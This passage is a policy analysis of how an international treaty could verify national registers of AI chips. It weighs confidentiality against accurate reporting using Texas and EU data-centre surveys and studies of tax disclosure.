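Sales records could help with the warehouse. If manufacturers gave the treaty body the serial numbers of all the chips they had sold into the country, inspectors could draw 150 and ask the national authority to account for each one. If 2% of the chips sold were missing from the operators' lists, the draw would have the same 95% chance of including at least one. The authority would need records of chips that had broken or left the country, so that inspectors didn't mistake those chips for violations.

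Baker and colleagues propose a similar check, in which inspectors follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. They acknowledge that chips already in circulation would be a challenge. Nvidia shipped almost 3.8 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, according to a study cited by Harack and colleagues. Many chips are sold through resellers, and Avellar and Grunewald describe a worldwide network of many small firms, too diffuse for anyone to trace every sale. Records from known manufacturers would also miss any chips that a state had made in secret.

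### Is ownership less sensitive than use?

Baker and colleagues argue that declarations of chip ownership are less sensitive than declarations of chip use. A declaration of use would contain a developer's model weights and algorithms, and anyone who stole these could profit from them directly. A declaration of ownership describes data centres, which is less useful to competitors. Their study included a literature review and interviews with 18 experts, but they support this claim with reasoning rather than evidence from leaks.

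The argument is convincing for a company that trains its own models. Operator A, however, rents out its chips and has no models to steal, so the most valuable entry in its record is the customer list. If it owns all its chips, a declaration of ownership would list only Operator A and none of its customers. Even if the military rented half of the 20,000-chip site, the declaration would show an ordinary commercial site.

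Some data-centre companies rent out only the building, and their customers install their own chips. A register of who owns the chips would therefore reveal these companies' customers. The treaty body could record only the operator of each site and leave the owners' names with the national authority. That would be enough detail for a cap on each country's chips but not for a cap on each company's.

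Military data centres are a harder case because their location and size may be secret. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy could use the declarations to choose targets. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged nuclear base locations, and add that deterrence and physical shielding could reduce the danger. The exchange shows that rivals can accept such a risk, but both Cold War powers also had missiles on submarines, which could survive an attack on the declared bases. A military that relied on two or three large data centres might have no comparable reserve.

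Others put more weight on the danger of disclosure. Harack and colleagues expect that armed forces that see chips as crucial to their power will not want inspectors to know where all their chips are. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that disclosing even basic facts, such as location or computing capacity, could inadvertently reveal other strategic information.

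Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres built in containers. Inspectors could check and monitor these data centres, and the state could then move them to undisclosed places. In the meantime, they advise governments to keep AI chips away from sensitive military equipment so that inspectors can visit the chips without seeing anything else.

### What works now and what is still research

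Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions. Did operators use their chips as they declared? Do the declared models, data and code follow the rules? Did known data centres also run large jobs that nobody declared? Are there hidden clusters? A state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever question inspectors are worst at answering, so answering three of them well is not enough.

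They then describe six "layers" of verification. Each could in principle be used alone to answer all four questions, so a state would have to defeat several at once to cheat without being caught.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run | Some features are on sale, but researchers with small budgets have broken similar ones |
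| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters record signs of activity such as power use, and analysts check whether the declared work explains them | Research; the analysis needs separate, secure computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Usable now, but the effect is uncertain |
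| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable now, but staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted communications and hacking | In use now, but other states cannot easily check the findings |

The layers that are ready all depend on people, so they may miss a secret kept by a small, loyal group. Baker and colleagues also warn that these layers will weaken if AI systems take over more of the work, because fewer people will know what a developer is doing. The warning applies less to a register of chips, since people still have to build, supply and repair a hidden data centre.

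Ordinary inspections can begin as soon as states grant access. Avellar and Grunewald rate them as highly effective but too costly for routine use. A cheaper option is a live video tour in which an auditor tells the person holding the camera where to go, although someone could use AI to fake the video.

Avellar and Grunewald also recommend measuring how long a chip takes to answer trusted servers at known locations. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. They think this method could be operating within about a year, though it would reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious because each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could send false answers from another place. They are concerned with governments that have large resources, whereas Avellar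 and Grunewald mainly want to make smuggling more expensive. The method is therefore closer to ready for export control than for a treaty between rivals.

Simple cryptographic commitments are also ready to use. Operator A could compute the fingerprint of a chip list today with free software. Commitments about what chips are computing are much harder to make, because inspectors have to trust the hardware that produces the fingerprints.

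Some recent AI chips support confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI developer Anthropic have tested this approach in a demonstration. For a chip register, such a program could compare manufacturers' sales records with operators' lists and report only the serial numbers that do not match.

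In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) judges that confidential computing is probably good enough to protect commercial secrets but not state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand an attack by a great power. For state secrets, he proposes a neutral data centre guarded by both sides, with hardware that makes commitments as it computes. He expects a complete system to need a few more years of research and engineering. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates from experts, who disagreed about whether special hardware could ever be good enough for checks between states. The most optimistic thought reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

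### Four designs for a register

The table applies these findings to Operator A, assuming that the treaty limits how many chips a country may have. In the third design, the treaty body holds the site totals and a fingerprint of the serial-number list, while the national authority keeps the list.

| Design | What a leak from the treaty body would reveal | What inspectors could verify | What they could miss |
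|---|---|---|---|
| Totals only | The country's 100,000 chips, from which Operator B could estimate Operator A's share | Whether the total is consistent with sales records and other outside estimates | Almost any false total that looks plausible |
| Site totals | The addresses of the three sites and the number of chips at each | Whether each site has the declared number, and whether a building seen from space is on the register | Chips that the operator has swapped or moved between visits |
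| Serial numbers held nationally | The same, plus the serial numbers that inspectors have sampled | Also whether particular chips are where the list says | One serial number on two countries' lists; small numbers of false entries |
| Full transfer | The same, plus all 70,000 serial numbers | Also whether any serial number appears twice, and where each declared chip has moved | Chips that are on nobody's list |

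Totals alone provide too little detail for any limit that a state might want to break. Moving to site totals sacrifices the most secrecy, because it gives foreigners the sites' addresses, but a treaty with inspections probably can't avoid this. For example, Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach every cluster within 12 hours from an international airport, which requires knowing where each cluster is.

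Once the treaty body has the addresses, adding a fingerprint requires Operator A to disclose little more. Each round of checks would reveal about 150 serial numbers, but inspectors could then detect a site that had sold its chips and replaced them with others.

Full transfer would mainly help inspectors find duplicate serial numbers. A smuggler could give a chip in one country the serial number of a chip in another, and nobody might notice if each country kept its list to itself. The two national authorities could compare hashes of the serial numbers alone, but serial numbers follow patterns, so someone could hash every plausible number and see which ones matched. Comparing the lists through confidential computing would avoid this if both governments trusted the hardware.

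Holding serial numbers nationally therefore seems the best choice for a treaty about clusters of thousands of chips, the scale Baker and colleagues studied. The case for full data transfer is stronger under the MIRI draft, because it covers much smaller clusters and requires governments to give the treaty body advance notice of every chip transfer.

The level of detail can also increase when something looks wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to ambiguous evidence in steps, first requesting an explanation, then opening a focused investigation, and only then seeking more intrusive access. If 150 checks turned up two false entries at Operator A, inspectors could ask for 1,500 more, or for the full list from one site, without other operators' serial numbers being sent abroad. Operator A could not rewrite its list in the meantime, because the treaty body would already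 have the fingerprint.

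## Whether confidentiality makes firms report accurately

Inspectors who sample a list cannot find a chip that Operator A never put on it, so a register still depends heavily on what firms choose to report. Industry groups and some officials argue that firms will report more, and more honestly, if the government keeps their answers secret. The argument has four steps:

1. Firms fear what competitors, attackers or the public would do with their data.
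2. The fear leads them to withhold reports or distort them.
3. A credible promise of confidentiality reduces the fear.
4. Reports therefore improve.

Any of these steps can fail. Operator A may worry about its customer list but not care who knows its chip models. It may miss a deadline because the form went to an old address. It may give the promise little weight because it has read about the hack of Bulgaria's tax agency. Even if it believes the promise, it may have another reason to lie, such as holding more chips than a treaty allows.

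A promise of confidentiality might persuade a firm to respond, but the response could still be incomplete or untruthful. Operator A could file on time but leave the customer column blank, or fill in every column but omit 10,000 chips in a warehouse. Officials can count the forms they receive and see which boxes are empty, but they can recognize a false figure only if they have something to compare it with. Most of the evidence therefore concerns only whether firms responded.

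### A model of the firm's choice

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a leak of Operator A's full report would cost it $200 million, and it puts the chance of a leak at 2%. The fine for a false report is $20 million, and the company expects a 10% chance of getting caught. If it cares only about money, it under-reports when:

leak risk × loss from a leak > chance of detection × fine

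The left side is $4 million and the right side is $2 million, so Operator A under-reports. The government can reverse this by improving secrecy or detection.

| Case | Leak risk | Expected loss from a leak | Chance of detection | Expected fine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | $4 million | 10% | $2 million | Under-reports |
| Better secrecy | 0.5% | $1 million | 10% | $2 million | Reports truthfully |
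| Better detection | 2% | $4 million | 25% | $5 million | Reports truthfully |

If the other values in the first row stay the same, a leak risk below 1%, a chance of detection above 20% or a fine above $40 million would be enough to make the firm report accurately. Confidentiality is therefore one of several tools, and a government that can catch false reports cheaply may not need much of it.

The model leaves out a motive that matters a great deal to a treaty, which is the wish to run more chips than the treaty allows. Suppose hiding some chips is also worth $3 million to Operator A for this reason. Even with perfect secrecy, that gain would exceed the expected fine of $2 million, and the company would report truthfully only if the chance of detection rose above 15%. Promises of secrecy and limits on how the data is used can reassure a firm that fears third parties, such as a tax inspector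 or an export-control office, but a treaty body cannot promise to ignore violations of the treaty, so they cannot reassure a firm that fears the body itself.

The model also assumes that Operator A knows the leak risk. Treaty bodies have had too few known breaches for anyone to tell a 2% risk from a 0.5% risk, so a government that improves its security still has to convince firms that it has done so. Many companies also report honestly simply because the law requires it.

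### Three attempts in Texas

Texas questioned data-centre operators in three ways in 2026, with very different results. The first was an annual water-use survey that large users must complete by law. The Texas Water Development Board sent it to 341 data-centre operators in January. KETR's *Texas asked data centers to report their water use* (2026) reports that only 17% had answered by a hearing in June. The board then sent reminders and direct messages, and Inside Climate News' *There’s No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators* reports that the response rate had reached 30%, or about 100 facilities, by 26 August.

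KSAT's *Despite tough talk from Abbott and Paxton, Texas penalties for data center* (2026) put the maximum fine for ignoring the survey at $500 and found that state officials did not know whether any data centre had ever paid one. The board cannot prosecute anyone itself. In the model, even if detection were certain, a $500 fine would outweigh a 2% leak risk only if the leak would cost the firm less than $25,000.

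The second attempt was a voluntary survey by the board and the Public Utility Commission, the state's electricity regulator. The first round covered 92 facilities. The agencies reopened it for ten days in July and ended with 155 facilities, about a quarter of which were not data centres. Analysts comparing the water use of different cooling systems could use only 57 of the 155, so even the firms that responded often did not supply enough data for the comparison.

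Confidentiality was one explanation for the low numbers. Connie Corona, the commission's executive director, told senators that many operators were worried about it. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said companies had to protect competitive information and suggested that the agencies aggregate and anonymize the answers, according to KRGV's *Texas leaders are asking data centers how much water they use*. But officials also had no complete list of operators' addresses, and some operators said they had never received the mandatory survey, a problem that promising confidentiality would not solve.

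### The audit that 95% of projects answered

The third attempt came with much more pressure. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking a connection to the grid. In a letter from the Office of the Texas Governor, he instructed officials to deny a connection to any project that failed to comply. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, stopped approving data centres of 75 megawatts or more to start operating, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. It also paused its study of the first group of projects waiting for a connection, known as Batch Zero.

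ERCOT then surveyed 461 projects. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) described more than 250 questions on subjects such as water, power, tax breaks and ownership. ERCOT said it might publish totals but would keep individual answers confidential. By early December, 95% of the projects had responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage*.

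This is the best Texan evidence for confidentiality, because ERCOT had offered what Diorio asked for and the response rate was about three times that of the water survey. But the sanction had also changed. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* explained that projects that did not respond would lose their place in Batch Zero. The 40,000 chips at Operator A's largest site cost about $1.25 billion. If they had a working life of five years, each month they waited for power would waste about $21 million. A company facing that loss would probably respond even if it expected its figures to be published.

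The response rate among smaller projects gives a slight clue to whether confidentiality or pressure led firms to answer. ERCOT surveyed 247 projects of at least 75 megawatts and 214 of between 25 and 75 megawatts. If 95% of all 461 answered, at least 89% of the smaller projects must have, although the pause on starting operations applied only to larger sites. But Abbott's threat to deny connections covered smaller projects too, so their response rate does not separate the effects of confidentiality and pressure. To separate them, ERCOT would have had to promise confidentiality to only some projects, chosen at random.

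The 95% figure is also weak evidence that the answers are complete or true. Chad Seely, an ERCOT senior vice president, promised a public "report card" on deficient responses, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). Each project had to attest that its answers were accurate. Yet Holland & Knight (2026) reported that regulators had conceded they had no explicit authority over the questions about community impact and would rely on voluntary attestations. ERCOT did check leases, deeds and permits for projects in Batch Zero. These documents can show that a developer is ready to build, but not that it forecast its water use honestly.

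The incentives rewarded firms for answering, whether or not their answers were accurate. In September Abbott had also halted environmental permits for data centres. He let permitting resume on 13 November because ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, although its findings were not due until 10 December.

### Six projects that agreed to publish

ERCOT later asked the projects for permission to publish their individual energy and water use, noise levels and GPS coordinates. Foxhall (2026) reported in *ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details* that only six of more than 400 had agreed by 3 December. Seely thought the reluctance was partly due to worries about revealing exact locations, so ERCOT offered to publish only the county.

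The low number is evidence that firms prefer secrecy when it has no consequences for them, but not that hundreds of projects would have ignored a compulsory survey with public answers. Projects that refuse will not even be embarrassed, because regulators do not plan to name them. ERCOT also would not let firms pick which facts to release, so a firm that objected only to publishing its noise figure had to refuse to publish anything. Some firms that refused may therefore have been willing to publish particular fields.

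KEDT reported that ERCOT planned to present its findings on 17 December and release the consenting projects' answers in January. The politics will have changed by then, because Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has pledged a moratorium on data centres. Developers who answered Abbott's questions to get a connection may have given information to a government that wants to stop their projects, and ERCOT's promise not to publish their answers does not address that risk.

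### Europe's confidential database

The European Commission guaranteed secrecy from the start, yet most operators did not file. *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) says that about 770 data centres, 36% of those eligible, had reported, which implies that nearly 1,400 had not. The Commission considered only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable. If the unreliable data were spread evenly across the sites, the database would hold good data for about 29% of eligible data centres.

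The low filing rate shows that secrecy alone was not enough to get operators to report. The Commission's reported fear that publicity would stop them from reporting may still be right, because the rate might have been even lower without secrecy. The 20% of data that was unreliable does not prove that firms lied, since a company may lack a meter for one building or misread a question.

Several other obstacles, which have little to do with leaks, could explain why so few filed. The duty was new, and the threshold of 500 kilowatts covered many small sites whose owners may not have known they had to report. The directive left penalties to the member states, which had until October 2025 to write most of its provisions into national law. A company that rents out space may also have to ask its tenants for figures.

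Some authorities were not collecting the data either. According to TechRadar, some national officials told Lighthouse Reports that they did not have the figures it requested. Lighthouse Reports considers the Netherlands among the most transparent countries, but only 24% of large Dutch data centres (44) published their electricity use, and 25% (47) published their water use.

The share of firms that file confidentially (36%) is only modestly higher than the share that publish (about 25%). We would expect a larger difference if fear of publicity were the main obstacle. The comparison is rough because the first figure covers the whole EU, while the second covers a single country with unusually open operators. The gap could be much wider in a typical member state.

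### Experiments with promises of secrecy

Survey researchers have tested the effect of confidentiality by promising it to some people at random and not to others. Eleanor Singer, Dawn Von Thurn and Esther Miller pooled the results of many such experiments in *Confidentiality Assurances and Response* (1995). They found that a promise improved responses slightly when the questions were sensitive, but made no reliable difference when they were harmless.

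A promise of confidentiality can even discourage people from responding. In a 1992 article, Singer, Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz reported that an elaborate assurance made people less willing to take part in a survey on ordinary subjects, apparently because it led them to expect intrusive questions. A ten-page confidentiality notice attached to a request for Operator A's chip models might have the same effect on its lawyers.

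Later work casts some doubt on the third step of the argument, that a more credible promise reduces fear. Mick Couper, Singer and colleagues (2008) described imaginary surveys to internet users and varied the stated chance that an outsider would see their answers. The stated chance had little effect on whether people said they would take part. The topic and people's own sense of the risk and harm mattered more. So if a government cut the real risk of a leak from 2% to 0.5% but firms' impressions stayed the same, their behaviour might not change.

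Stronger protection can encourage accurate reporting where an ordinary promise of confidentiality does not. Laura Boudreau, Sylvain Chassang and colleagues (2023) asked garment workers in Bangladesh about harassment by their managers. For some workers, a computer recorded a random share of "no" answers as "yes", so that a recorded "yes" could not expose anyone. With this method, reports of physical harassment were more than three times as common as with direct questions. Inspectors could not use it for chip counts, because they need the true figure for each site. But a cryptographic commitment has a similar advantage, since Operator A need not trust anyone to guard a list that it never sends.

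A legal duty to respond seems to have a larger effect than a promise of confidentiality. In 2003 the US Census Bureau told a random group of households that its American Community Survey was voluntary instead of compulsory. The share who returned the form by post fell by about 20 percentage points, even though the bureau protected their answers in the same way.

All of these studies concern individuals, and a company is likely to behave differently. It can pay a lawyer to read the secrecy statute, and it may lose millions if a competitor obtains its data. A well-drafted law could therefore affect it more than a sentence on a form affects a householder. But a company that faces inspections and fines already has less freedom to give false answers. The experiments also rarely checked whether answers were true, and researchers usually assumed that people who admitted more were being more honest.

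### What happened when tax records were public

Tax records provide better evidence on truthful reporting, partly because some countries have published them. Norway has long let people look up what others earn and pay in tax. Until 2001, they generally had to visit an office to see the list, except where local groups printed and sold it. Newspapers then put the whole list online in searchable form.

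Erlend Bø, Joel Slemrod and Thor Thoresen used this change in *Taxes on the Internet* (2015) to compare places where printed lists had circulated widely with places where the internet made the records much easier to see. Business owners' reported income rose by about 3% more in the places where access became much easier. The study focused on business owners because employers report wages directly to the tax authority, which leaves employees little room to cheat. Neighbours can notice when someone with a new boat reports a very low income, and the business owners presumably knew this.

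Publicity seems to have worked less well in Japan. Until the mid-2000s, tax offices there published the names and taxable incomes of companies that reported more than 40 million yen. Makoto Hasegawa, Jeffrey Hoopes and colleagues (2013) found unusually many companies just below that line, which suggests that some had lowered their reported income to stay off the list. They found no evidence that reported corporate income fell after Japan stopped publishing the names, so publicity had probably not made companies much more honest overall.

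The two results are compatible. Norway published everyone's figures, so a business owner could not avoid publication by reporting slightly less, whereas a Japanese company close to the threshold could. If a government published the entries of all sites with at least 10,000 chips, Operator A would have a reason to report 9,990 at its smallest site, or to move ten chips elsewhere. Publishing every site's entry would remove that incentive but expose many more firms.

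Publicity does not guarantee accurate reports even without a threshold effect. American factories report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public inventory. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) compared those reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always match the readings. It took independent measurements to reveal the problem, even though the reports were public.

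A Danish study suggests that independent records can matter more for accurate reporting than secrecy or publicity. Henrik Kleven and colleagues (2011) ran an experiment in which the tax authority audited a randomly chosen half of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The audits showed that people hid almost none of the income that an employer or bank had also reported to the tax authority, but a substantial share of the income that no one else had reported. The same confidentiality rules covered both kinds of income. For chips, the equivalent of the employer's report would be a supplier's record of its deliveries to Operator A.

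### Whether secrecy removes outside checks

Critics of confidential registers object that outsiders cannot check secret figures. Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam who estimates the environmental impact of AI, told Schmidt and Joyner that the industry has "a real interest in keeping the numbers hidden". Charles Perry, a Texas state senator, said at the hearing that Inside Climate News covered that companies using a public resource should have no confidentiality about how much water they take.

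If this objection is right, secrecy in the model can lower both the expected loss from a leak and the expected fine for under-reporting. Suppose a strict secrecy law cuts the leak risk from 2% to 0.5%, which lowers the expected loss to $1 million. If the law also prevents outsiders from spotting errors, the chance of detection might fall from 10% to 4%, which would lower the expected fine to $800,000. Operator A would still under-report. The law would make it report accurately only if the chance of detection stayed above 5%.

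But publishing everything would be worse for the most sensitive fields, because it turns a possible loss into a certain one. If publishing the customer list alone cost Operator A $50 million, a company that cared only about money would not report it truthfully, even if detection were certain and the fine were $20 million. Almost nobody outside the company could check the list, either. Publication makes sense for facts that outsiders can check and that cost a firm little to disclose. If publishing the power capacity of its largest site cost Operator A $1 million, the original expected fine of $2 million would be enough to make it report truthfully, and any help from grid engineers or residents would further raise the chance of detection.

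Officials can also make up for some of the lost scrutiny by using other organizations' records. The Texas water board already estimates missing figures from past use and other sources. Its planning director, Temple McKinnon, called this "forensic accounting" at the June hearing, KETR reported. A compute authority could compare Operator A's report with electricity bills, customs records and chip suppliers' sales without publishing any of them. These checks would be more reliable than a neighbour's impression, but the agency needs the staff and the will to make them. In Texas, officials knew which operators had ignored the water survey and for years did little about it.

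Publishing which firms have filed would put some pressure on the firms and the authority. The authority could list the sites for which it has received a report, with the dates of the latest filing and any inspection, while keeping chip counts, serial numbers and customers secret. A resident who noticed a large building with rows of cooling units could check whether it was on the list, and a journalist could ask why the authority had not inspected a site for three years. For Operator A's largest site, whose address is probably already in a planning file, the entry would tell an attacker almost nothing new. Sites with secret government tenants would need an exception, and the authority could list those by county, as ERCOT has offered to do.
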